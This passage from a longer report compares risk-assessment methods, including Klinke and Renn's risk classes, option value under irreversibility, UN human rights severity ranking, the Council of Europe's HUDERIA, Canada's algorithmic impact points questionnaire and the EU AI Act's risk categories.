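| Cyclops | Large damage, unknown probability | An earthquake | Study the probability and guard against surprises |
| Pythia | Unknown damage and unknown probability | Releasing genetically modified plants | Act with precaution, limit the release and do research |
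| Pandora's box | Widespread, persistent and irreversible damage, with much else unknown | Long-lived organic pollutants | Develop substitutes and restrict or ban the source |
| Cassandra | High damage and high probability, but a long delay | Gradual climate change | Strengthen long-term commitments |
| Medusa | Low damage and probability according to experts, but great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust, inform people and do more research |

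Klinke and Renn group the responses to risk into three types. The Damocles and Cyclops classes call for risk-based policies, which aim to lower the damage or probability directly. Pythia and Pandora's box call for precaution, because nobody knows enough to calculate the risk. Cassandra and Medusa call for discussion with the public, since people take Cassandra risks too lightly and fear Medusa risks too much.

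A ranking by expected loss would miss these differences. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, while a common household tool kills one person a year. Both cause one expected death a year, but the plant needs containment and evacuation plans, while the tool needs a better blade guard. For a Pandora's box risk, nobody may be able to calculate an expected loss. Officials can still observe that a chemical spreads around the world and doesn't break down, and can restrict it for that reason before anyone knows exactly what harm it does.

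The classes still depend on judgment. The scheme treats gradual warming as a Cassandra risk but self-reinforcing warming, in which the first changes cause further warming, as a Pythia risk, so the policy response depends on which part of climate change an official is considering. Calling a risk a Medusa also sides with experts against the public, which is a problem if the experts turn out to be wrong. Officials can correct the mistake by moving the risk to another class when new research justifies it.

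Like the Action Priority table, the scheme doesn't rank risks within a class. WBGU acknowledges that nobody can guard against every global risk and intends the classes as a basis for setting priorities, but they indicate a type of policy without specifying how much to spend on it. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) later applied the approach to risks whose effects spread well beyond where the harm starts.

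### Why irreversibility changes a decision

In the Pandora's box class, irreversibility is a reason for precaution. Economists explain more precisely why an irreversible action deserves extra caution, even when its possible loss is no larger than a reversible action's.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in important cases, lower the net benefit of an activity and justify restricting it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their example of officials deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If the officials later learn that the other choice was worth more, they can still log a forest they preserved but can't restore one they logged. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion, also in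 1974, and called it the "irreversibility effect".

In a simple example, an action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 12. Someone can act now, or give up 2 to wait, learn which outcome would occur, and act only if it is good. In a third case, the person acts now but can undo the action if it goes badly, which reduces the total loss from 12 to 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
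|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Wait and learn, then decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 2 | 4 |
| Act now, with a way back | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 | 5.6 |

Acting now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But if the action is irreversible, waiting is worth more than three times as much as acting now. If the action can be reversed cheaply, acting now is best, because trying it costs less than waiting to find out.

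Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. There are two periods, and the uncertainty disappears at the start of the second. A person who develops the land in the first period is committed to development in the second, while a person who preserves it can still choose. The value of being able to choose after learning is:

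Option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

"E" means the expected value, and "develop" and "preserve" stand for the benefits of each choice in the second period. The first term is the expected benefit of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the expected benefit of choosing before learning them. In the example, developing is the risky action and preserving is worth 0. The first term is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the second is the larger of 1.2 and 0, so the option value is 4.8. Waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than this. Here it costs 2, so waiting is better than acting now by 2.8.

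Option value in this sense can never be negative, because a person who learns more can always make the same choice as before. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the decision maker in the example cares only about the average result and still prefers to wait. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept of option value, which depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

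Analysts commonly make the mistake of replacing the uncertain future with its average before comparing the choices. They then expect to face the same gamble later, worth 1.2, and subtract the cost of waiting to get −0.8, so waiting looks worse than acting now or doing nothing. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this.

The example also shows why reversibility is a matter of degree. If undoing the action leaves a total loss of *c*, acting now is worth 6 − 0.4*c*, so it is better to act now when *c* is below 5 and to wait when *c* is above 5. An assessor who records only "reversible" or "irreversible" would give the same label to total losses of 1 and 8, although it is better to act now in the first case and wait in the second.

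A one-off severity rating has a related weakness, because it describes the hazard and leaves out the decision maker's other choices. In the first two rows of the table, the action has the same 0.4 probability of a loss of 12, so a risk matrix would put it in the same cell whether or not the decision maker could wait. A reversibility rating would help by flagging the decision for a second look. But it wouldn't show whether waiting is worthwhile, which also depends on what the decision maker could learn and how soon.

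A single number can take irreversibility fully into account. The expected values of 1.2, 4 and 5.6 do so because the calculation includes the later decision. The OECD likewise explains that analysts can reformulate the usual cost-benefit rule to allow for uncertainty and irreversibility, as long as there is also an opportunity to learn. The number is wrong only when the calculation leaves out the later decision. However, the calculation needs real quantities instead of ordinal ratings, and analysts must predict what people will know in the future, which can be harder than estimating the harm itself.

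### When waiting doesn't help

Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. In the example, the decision maker would lose 2 by waiting and then face the same gamble, for a value of −0.8. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay often reduces the total benefit and can mean missing the chance to act at all. It also distinguishes reversible effects that fade on their own from those that people have to work to reverse. A polluted river might clear within a few years once a factory stops discharging into it, while polluted soil might stay polluted until someone pays to remove it.

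Another difficulty is that people sometimes learn only by acting. For example, someone has to plant a new crop to find out how it affects local insects. A small trial that the farmer can end is better than either waiting or planting everywhere, because it provides the information while limiting the loss. Fisher's basic model leaves out this possibility, since its uncertainty disappears with time whatever anyone does.

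The model also allows only two choices, to develop or not. Later economists asked whether irreversibility still favours caution when people can choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Is every action irreversible?

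Sunstein objects to the concept of irreversibility on the grounds that time runs in only one direction, so every action is irreversible in some respect. A person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody can have the oil during those five years. If every action counts as irreversible, an assessor can't use irreversibility to identify which actions need special care.

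One reply is that people call a loss "irreversible" when it is serious and restoring the earlier state would be impossible or extremely expensive within a relevant period. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but too minor to need a special policy. On this reading, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but is not a reason for alarm by itself. American courts apply a similar test when asked to halt a project before trial, looking for harm that is both irreparable and serious. An assessor who accepts this view could reasonably include permanence in the severity rating, if the scale defines how much it adds.

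Another reply is to judge an action by the option value it destroys, meaning the value of the choices it closes off that people may want after they learn more. The lost afternoon of tennis closes off almost nothing of value, while logging the redwoods closes off every later use of the forest as a wilderness. This test doesn't need a sharp line between reversible and irreversible actions, because the loss can be large or small.

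The test can be hard to apply because there are often irreversible losses on both sides of a decision. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that moderate cuts now would buy an option to stop or slow warming later at a lower cost. But a power company that builds cleaner plants can't recover its money if warming turns out to be mild, and switching from coal to nuclear power creates permanent risks. Fisher therefore concluded that irreversibility alone doesn't show whether to invest in emission cuts sooner or later. Sunstein thinks the likely losses from warming justify more investment, but he bases this on the size and probability of the losses on each side.

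Waiting to learn more is not always the cautious choice. Waiting leaves the redwoods standing, but waiting to regulate emissions lets greenhouse gases accumulate. An assessor who rates only the proposed action will miss any irreversible effects of doing nothing.

Sunstein's other reply is that when people call the extinction of tigers irreversible, they often mean that the loss is different in kind from a loss of money and that nothing could replace the animals. He calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that people don't value them on the same scale as money. They aren't infinitely valuable, since people pay to reduce the risk of losing a species, and a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on it. But converting the loss into dollars hides what people object to, even if the amount is large.

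This view of irreversibility favours a risk profile, while the argument from option value can support a single expected value. An assessment can use both. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" when they assess a proposed action, and human rights law also gives separate attention to irremediable harm. An agency can publish its expected-value calculation and list the permanent losses separately, so that readers who reject the price it put on a species can still see what would be lost.

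## Human rights assessment: scale, scope and irremediable harm

The main standard for human rights assessment is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should find out how their activities could harm people's rights, prevent that harm, and remedy any harm they fail to prevent. Few companies can deal with every problem at once, so the principles also cover which to address first.

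### What makes an impact severe

Under the commentary to Principle 14, companies judge severity by an impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN human rights office explains these terms in its guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012). Scale is the depth of the impact, and scope is its breadth, including people it will affect only later. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. Money counts only to the extent that it can restore them. For example, back pay can restore a worker who was underpaid for a month, but money cannot restore a worker who lost a hand.

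An impact needs only one of the three characteristics to count as severe, so low breadth can't offset great depth. The benefits model that wrongly cut off 300 people, some of whom lost their homes, is severe on depth alone. The retailer's chatbot misled two million customers, but that breadth counts only if the chatbot harmed a human right. The guide's list of rights includes social security and protection from forced eviction but not prompt refunds, so some of the weighing of harms happens in choosing the list, before anyone rates an impact.

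A company also judges severity by comparing its impacts with each other, not with a fixed scale, so the most severe impact at a bank might be a minor one at a mine.

### Severity before likelihood

Under Principle 24, a company that has to choose which human rights impacts to address first should begin with those "that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The guide's example of delay involves workers whose employer has dismissed them unfairly. If the company takes too long to respond, they may move away to find other work, which makes it harder to give them their jobs back.

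Suppose a software company finds three problems and rates each from 1 to 5:

| Problem | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Order under Principle 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition could lead police to detain and torture the wrong person | 1 | 5 | 5 | First |
| Scheduling software has unfairly dismissed 40 workers, who will soon move away | 5 (already happened) | 3 | 15 | Second |
| Payroll software pays 10,000 workers two days late | 5 (already happened) | 3 | 15 | Third |

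Multiplying ranks the torture risk last and ties the dismissals with the late wages. Principle 24 puts torture first because it is the most severe, and puts the dismissals ahead of the late wages because the company can still pay the wages next month. More accurate numbers would not remove this difference, because an expected-harm calculation could also rank a common, moderate problem above a rare, terrible one.

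Under the guide, probability matters for harm that has not happened yet, but a low probability alone "cannot justify reducing the priority" of work on a severe impact. A company that wants to postpone such work should look mainly at whether anyone could restore the victims to their previous situation. This is close to ranking impacts by severity first and using likelihood to help decide between those of similar severity.

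The weakness of this rule is that it sets no minimum likelihood, so assessors have to choose a cut-off themselves. Almost any business activity, including running delivery vans, carries some chance of killing someone. A company that took the guidance literally could spend its whole budget on preventing very unlikely deaths before it addressed common injuries such as broken legs.

Other methods give likelihood more or less weight. A Dutch model sorts AI systems only by how seriously they interfere with rights. Serious interference needs a justification, medium interference needs due diligence, and minor interference has no specific conditions. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) calls the model incomplete because it ignores probability. NomoGaia's *Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends a matrix of likelihood and extent to show which risks need the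 most immediate action. To follow the UN guidance, such a matrix would need red cells for severe impacts even in its lowest likelihood row, where Cox's conditions rule out red.

### HUDERIA, from scoping to triage

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has adapted these ideas to AI. Its method, HUDERIA, covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the methodology, which the Council's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, and a resource model of questions and examples, approved in February 2026. Both are voluntary guidance for companies and public bodies.

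The process starts with a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), which has four steps:

1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system's purpose, its data, how much humans control it, and whom it might affect.
2. **Risk factors.** The team looks for conditions that make harm more likely, in the setting where people will use the system, in its design, and in the way its operators will run it.
3. **Mapping.** For each area of concern and each affected group, the team makes a first estimate of scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
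4. **Triage.** The team decides whether the system should go ahead and how much further assessment it needs.

One of the resource model's questions for the second step is how many people the system could affect. Its example of a system that affects a "small" number is a chatbot that a charity with 60 employees uses to tell survivors of domestic violence about shelters and their legal rights. Its "very large" example is an identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people. A team also needs to assess how serious the harm could be, because one wrong answer about a shelter from the charity's chatbot could lead to someone's death.

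The methodology defines the four variables as follows. The questions in the last column apply them to the benefits model.

| Variable | Meaning | Question about the benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the expected consequence is | Which claimants would suffer most without their payments? |
| Scope | How many people the harm affects, and over what period | What share of low-income families would it reach, and for how long? |
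| Reversibility | How far, and with how much effort, people can return to a similar or equivalent situation | Could an evicted family get a home again? |
| Probability | How likely the harm is, based on data and judgment | How often does the model wrongly stop a payment? |

"Scope" is broader here than in the UN principles because it combines breadth with duration. A short harm to many people and a long harm to a few could therefore get the same rating. The methodology also tells teams to consider people's vulnerability under scale, scope and reversibility. This makes sense if a team keeps the ratings separate, but adding them up may count the same disadvantage three times.

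At triage, a team can end the process if the system is unlikely to affect rights or if the impacts would be insignificant. It can also veto a system whose use is incompatible with human rights. In other cases, it weighs benefits against risks using "zero questions", which include whether existing methods would do the job better, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the team has the people and money to manage the risks.

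Letting a system leave the process because its impacts are "unlikely" fits poorly with the UN guidance. A team could use this exit for a policing tool with a small chance of putting an innocent person in prison. The methodology allows this exit but doesn't require it, so a careful team could use it only for mild harms.

For systems with serious potential impacts, the next steps may include consulting the people they could affect, assessing the same four variables more fully, and writing a mitigation plan. In order of preference, the plan should avoid harm, reduce it, restore the victims to their situation before the harm, or compensate them.

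### Choosing how to combine the ratings

Earlier versions of HUDERIA gave more direction on combining the ratings. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). The proposal included a "risk index number" that added ratings for gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood. Severity could contribute up to 6 points and likelihood up to 4. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* criticises the index for leaving this ratio unexplained and for tying irreversibility to gravity. Adding the ratings also lets a high likelihood make up for a low severity, which the UN guidance discourages.

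The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) set the goal of "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a uniform approach. Pak's *Introducing the HUDERIA* (2024) presented a version with a mechanism for combining scale, scope and likelihood, but the approved methodology only suggests that users consider establishing one. They may choose a quantitative calculation, a matrix, or a qualitative or rule-based procedure, and the authorities or the project team make the final decision.

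The Council of Europe suggests factors that a method might take into account. For human rights, these include both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, they include widespread and long-lasting effects.

Multiplying scale by scope is a poor way to apply the human rights advice. On five-level scales, the gravest harm to the fewest people scores 5 × 1 = 5, and the slightest harm to the most people scores 1 × 5 = 5. A moderate harm to a moderate number of people scores 3 × 3 = 9, higher than both of the cases that the methodology singles out. A rule that requires a full assessment if either rating is 4 or more would cover both cases. It would not cover the moderate case, but the team could add a condition for that.

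### Pilots and agreement between raters

When the Council of Europe was first planning HUDERIA, ECNL and Data & Society, which have published research on assessing AI systems, warned that developing and testing a workable method would take a lot of work. According to a presentation by Pak, seven states later volunteered for a pilot, and five of them submitted an AI system for a trial in June and early July 2024. The presentation does not include results.

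Ukraine ran a longer pilot in 2024 and 2025. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation gave each participating company a mentor with legal expertise. The products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app, a career-planning tool and software that fills out doctors' reports. In *From Treaty to Practice*, Leslie and Klymchuk describe the feedback as "strikingly constructive". Participants asked for basic training in human rights and for more concrete examples to help them rate severity for different groups. The second request suggests that the definitions alone weren't enough for them to choose a rating.

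Leslie helped design HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises the ministry, so their account is not independent. They also don't measure whether two teams would have rated a product the same way or whether the process prevented any harm. Ukraine has since added HUDERIA to its AI sandbox, a programme where startups test products with official support. A follow-up project there will create simpler assessment tools and an AI-assisted prototype, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups*.

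No published study appears to have measured how well assessors agree when they rate impacts on rights. The nearest evidence comes from ratings of AI harms in general. For *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers think about harms, seven raters judged 895 possible harms, with three raters for each. They used a four-point scale to rate how much they agreed with the statements "this harm is likely to happen" and "this harm is severe". Agreement among the raters averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The statements didn't define "severe", which probably lowered agreement.

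Using expert raters may not be enough to fix this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's answers about mental health. Only about 19% of the variation in a single expert's severity ratings reflected real differences between the answers. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised this to about 41%. The experts consistently disagreed most about the highest-stakes answers because they had different views of what AI should do in mental health care. Averaging makes the ratings more stable but hides a disagreement about values that decision-makers need to know about.

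### Can rights share one scale?

Opponents of a single scale base their argument on international human rights law, which has no hierarchy of rights. The United Nations guide describes rights as indivisible and interdependent, and the commentary to Principle 11 adds that a company's good works do "not offset a failure to respect human rights". On this view, a company can't make up for forced labour at one factory by building a clinic at another, but a compensatory score could allow that. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* similarly criticises the Dutch model for putting fundamental rights on the same level as other interests and public values.

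Opponents reply that rights conflict, and that refusing to compare them doesn't avoid the choice. A filter that removes threats against journalists will also remove some lawful speech. Whoever sets its threshold decides how much speech to give up for how much safety, with or without a score. Backer (2025), in *The UNGP*, a draft commentary on the principles, complains that people sometimes recite indivisibility like an incantation that ends the discussion, and notes that inalienable rights can still be restricted, for example for public order. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes making the trade-off openly: assessors would rate likelihood and severity, and could then accept a system if its benefits significantly outweighed the harm.

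That proposal doesn't settle who should bear the harm. The benefits model might save taxpayers millions while harming 300 people. Opponents of a single scale can also answer that a company can set priorities without making such trades. Under Principle 24, companies rank impacts rather than rights, so they can address the exposure of an informant's home address before a minor risk to health. They still have to deal with the health risk afterwards. This is a good answer as long as the company addresses every impact on its list, but if the money runs out first, the ranking determines who goes without protection.

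Critics of uncombined ratings worry that assessors can use them to justify any result. Suppose a ministry approves one system because its harm is grave but affects few people, then approves another because its harm is widespread but slight. Each decision sounds reasonable, but the same reasoning would approve any system that isn't bad on both dimensions. The ministry has no rule for combining the ratings, so nobody can show that it broke one. Steptoe (2026) argues that an effective system needs consistent indicators of harm drawn from human rights law, but acknowledges that a standard courts could apply is hard to develop. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* offers a more numerical approach, with a questionnaire and a matrix that scores impacts on specific rights.

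A determined assessor can still manipulate a formula, though, as the CVSS user did by picking a false answer to get a particular score. A formula also won't give consistent scores if raters agree as little as they did for *Farsight*. Choosing the rule before anyone sees the ratings would address more of the complaint, and the rule could be a veto, a decision table or a sum. HUDERIA lets a government impose one method on all its agencies in advance but doesn't require it, so a team that dislikes the result of its matrix can still switch to a qualitative review.

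## Government rules: Canada's points questionnaire and the EU's risk categories

HUDERIA lets each team choose how to combine its ratings, but Canada's federal government has made that choice for its departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such software, a department must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers earn points, and the total determines how much human supervision the system needs. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into categories, mostly by purpose, instead of using points.

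### 169 points and four levels

The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Typical subject | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Why the department is automating, and whom it serves | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | What the system can do and who built it | 9 | 17 | 10% |
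| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and learns during use | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how lasting and reversible they are | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | Personal information, security classification and bias | 16 | 55 | 33% |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risk, such as consulting people, checking its data and offering a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

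The directive also describes each level in words. The descriptions and duties in this table come from its 2023 version, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Typical impact | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The software may | No special approval |
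| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human must | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The mitigation deduction can determine whether a human must make the final decision. Suppose a system has a risk score of 95, which is 56%, or Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, it just misses the 80% needed for the deduction and the system stays at Level III. If it earns 62, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system may make final decisions without a human. The department could get this deduction without consulting anyone, since consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points. The safeguards also don't have to address the main danger. Good privacy protection counts towards the deduction even if the worst thing the system could do is wrongly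 refuse someone a pension.

### An irreversible harm at Level II

The words and the points can give different results. In the example below, one imaginary system uses a short list of fixed rules to decide whether to deport people, and the other is a complex machine-learning tool that uses medical files to award temporary parking permits. The points are invented but stay within each area's limit.

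| Area | Deportation rules | Parking permits |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 6 | 17 |
| System | 4 | 13 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 12 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 10 |
| Data | 10 | 48 |
| Total | 82 (49%) | 104 (62%) |
| Level | II | III |

The deportation rules get the maximum impact score, which is more than any real system is likely to get, but they still end up at Level II. The directive describes irreversible and perpetual impacts as Level IV. The parking tool has only brief effects, but its data and complexity put it one level above the deportation rules.

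Points from all areas are added together, so a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. The impact area can contribute at most 31% of the maximum total, which by itself would put a system at Level II. The other five areas can contribute 69%, so a system could reach Level III with no points for impact. Reversibility is only one of the subjects in the impact area, whose 20 questions are worth an average of 2.6 points each.

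The points for complex algorithms and sensitive data can be defended because both create more ways for a decision to go wrong, so these questions partly measure likelihood. A simple list of rules is also easier to check than a complex algorithm. But a mistake in a simple rule can still get someone deported, and the total doesn't show how much of it comes from likelihood and how much from harm. The government could fix the worst cases by setting a minimum level, for example by putting any system with irreversible effects on people's rights at Level III or above, whatever its total.

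So far the government has instead moved its wording closer to the points. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page stated that reversibility and duration distinguish the levels. The current page adds the system's context and the risk from its data. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed similar additions to the description of every level. The additions make the descriptions match the scoring better but give less weight to reversibility and duration.

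### How departments use the questionnaire

Departments must publish their results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model used in employment insurance work lists "None" under the duties for training, continuity planning and approval. Under the 2023 directive, only Level I has no training duty, so the model must have scored 25% or less, which would be about 42 points on the current scale. The document includes the questions and the department's answers, so a reader who thinks the level is too low can look for the answer that caused it.

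Outsiders can check the weights too, because the government publishes the tool's code. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains that officials set the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. That is a reasonable way to build a checklist, but it doesn't show that 104 points mean more danger than 82. The Forum, a privacy research group, warns that misusing measurements can leave a gap between what people want such tools to do and what the tools actually do.

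Canadian departments score their own systems, and if nobody knows the answer to a question, the department must select the option with the fewest points. As a result, a department that has never studied whether its decisions are reversible gets a lower score than one that has found they aren't. CVSS 4.0, by contrast, assumes the worst when information about threats is missing.

Outside experts provide some check on how departments rate their systems. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review for Levels II to IV, with at least one expert at Levels II and III. Level I systems need no review, so a department that wrongly rates a system at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the error.

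Published evidence on compliance is scarce. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but that nobody had developed one (transcript on openparliament.ca). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, listed peer review, explanations and the timing of publication among the challenges.

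The 2024 draft proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule the software. These records could be used to test the score. If Level II systems led to more serious complaints than Level III systems, the weights would be wrong. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments improved testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, and added more detailed questions about impacts. No published study appears to have asked two teams to score the same system, so nobody knows how much the level depends on who fills in the form.

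### Categories without a score

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but classifying a system doesn't require calculating either. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It treats other systems as high-risk if they are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or if their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be identified as AI, and most of the rest are subject to few or no requirements. General-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice.

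The benefits model that wrongly cut off 300 people is high-risk because the list includes deciding who gets public assistance. A benefits model that made one mistake in ten million decisions would be in the same category. The retailer's chatbot isn't on the list, so it would only have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, even though it misled two million of them. The lawmakers weighed probability and severity when they wrote the list, and their judgment applies to every system with the same use.

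The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| What the rules cover | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

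Other systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. New units of the same model are also exempt. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements.

From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system wasn't designed for this, the ban applies only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Likelihood therefore still matters in the strictest category, though it is a condition for the ban rather than a number.

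### Adding a use to the list

Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the Annex III list if it falls within one of the eight areas and its risk is at least as great as that of a use already listed. The article lists eleven criteria for judging the risk. The questions below apply them to imaginary software that chooses which households an electricity company disconnects for unpaid bills.

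| Criterion | Question about the software |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Does it choose the households or only print the notices? |
| Extent of use | How many companies use it? |
| Data | Does it process health records? |
| Autonomy | Can an employee stop a disconnection? |
| Past harm | Have authorities received documented complaints? |
| Potential harm | How badly would people suffer, how many, and would one group suffer more? |
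| Dependence | Can a household opt out of the decision? |
| Vulnerability and power | Are the customers too old, ill or poor to resist? |
| Correction or reversal | How easily can the company restore the supply? |
| Benefits | Would it cause fewer wrongful disconnections than staff do? |
| Existing law | Can customers already get redress, and does the law already prevent the harm? |

The EU's criteria cover breadth under both extent of use and potential harm, and depth under potential harm. Reversibility has its own criterion, under which an outcome that damages someone's health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible. If a power disconnection stops a patient's breathing machine, restoring the power within the hour doesn't make the outcome easily reversible. Canada's points questionnaire has no equivalent rule.

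The Commission has to decide whether the software's risk is at least as great as that of a listed system, such as one for credit scoring. This comparison is the weak point because the article, like the EU's criteria for environmental assessments, has no rule for weighing one dimension against another. The Commission can also weigh benefits against harms as it sees fit.

### Exemptions and rights assessments

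Some software used in a listed area does very little. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four kinds of work. In a benefits office, these might be:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting letters by type
- improving work that a person has finished, such as correcting the grammar of a decision letter
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, such as an officer who has become unusually strict, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them
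- preparing for an assessment, such as translating a claimant's documents

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, even if it otherwise qualifies. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or behaviour.

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. Before selling the system, it must document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation kept the registration requirement but removed the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The database will still show which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but the public will have less to check than in Canada, where departments publish their questionnaire answers.

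Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk uses. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it could affect, the specific risks to those people, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to the authority. The Act sets no score or pass mark and doesn't prescribe a method, so an organisation could use HUDERIA to identify and rate the risks.

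The 2026 regulation lets organisations reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. It also requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. The questionnaire may look a little like Canada's, but the answers won't determine the system's risk category.

Ljungholm (2026) wants the rights assessment to cover every high-risk commercial use. At present, a town hall that uses AI to reject job applicants must do this assessment, but a private company using the same software usually doesn't have to, though it must meet other high-risk duties.

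### Where the two approaches differ

The EU's list is more predictable for someone planning a product. A company that intends to screen job applicants can see at once that its use is listed, whereas a Canadian department must answer 106 questions to learn its level, and a later design change could alter that level. Once the answers are settled, the Canadian result is more predictable, because the same answers always give the same level. The EU exemption depends on whether a risk is "significant", which is harder to predict. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the final text of the amendments, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

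People can manipulate both systems. A Canadian department can choose not to investigate some questions, or collect a few more mitigation points. An EU provider can word its product description carefully, since classification depends heavily on the intended purpose. The 2026 regulation does not count AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency as a safety component of a product, so software that only shortens the wait for a lift would be outside the high-risk category on this basis. However, the regulation does include any system whose failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider calls it. A provider that deliberately misclassifies a system to avoid the rules can also be fined.

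Canada treats borderline systems more gradually than the EU does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places systems that only support a decision within the directive's scope, so a tool that prepares a claim for an officer might need an assessment and end up at Level I. In the EU, the same tool is either high-risk, with a long list of duties, or exempt from nearly all of them. Canada's percentage bands also have sharp cutoffs, but crossing one changes only some of the duties.

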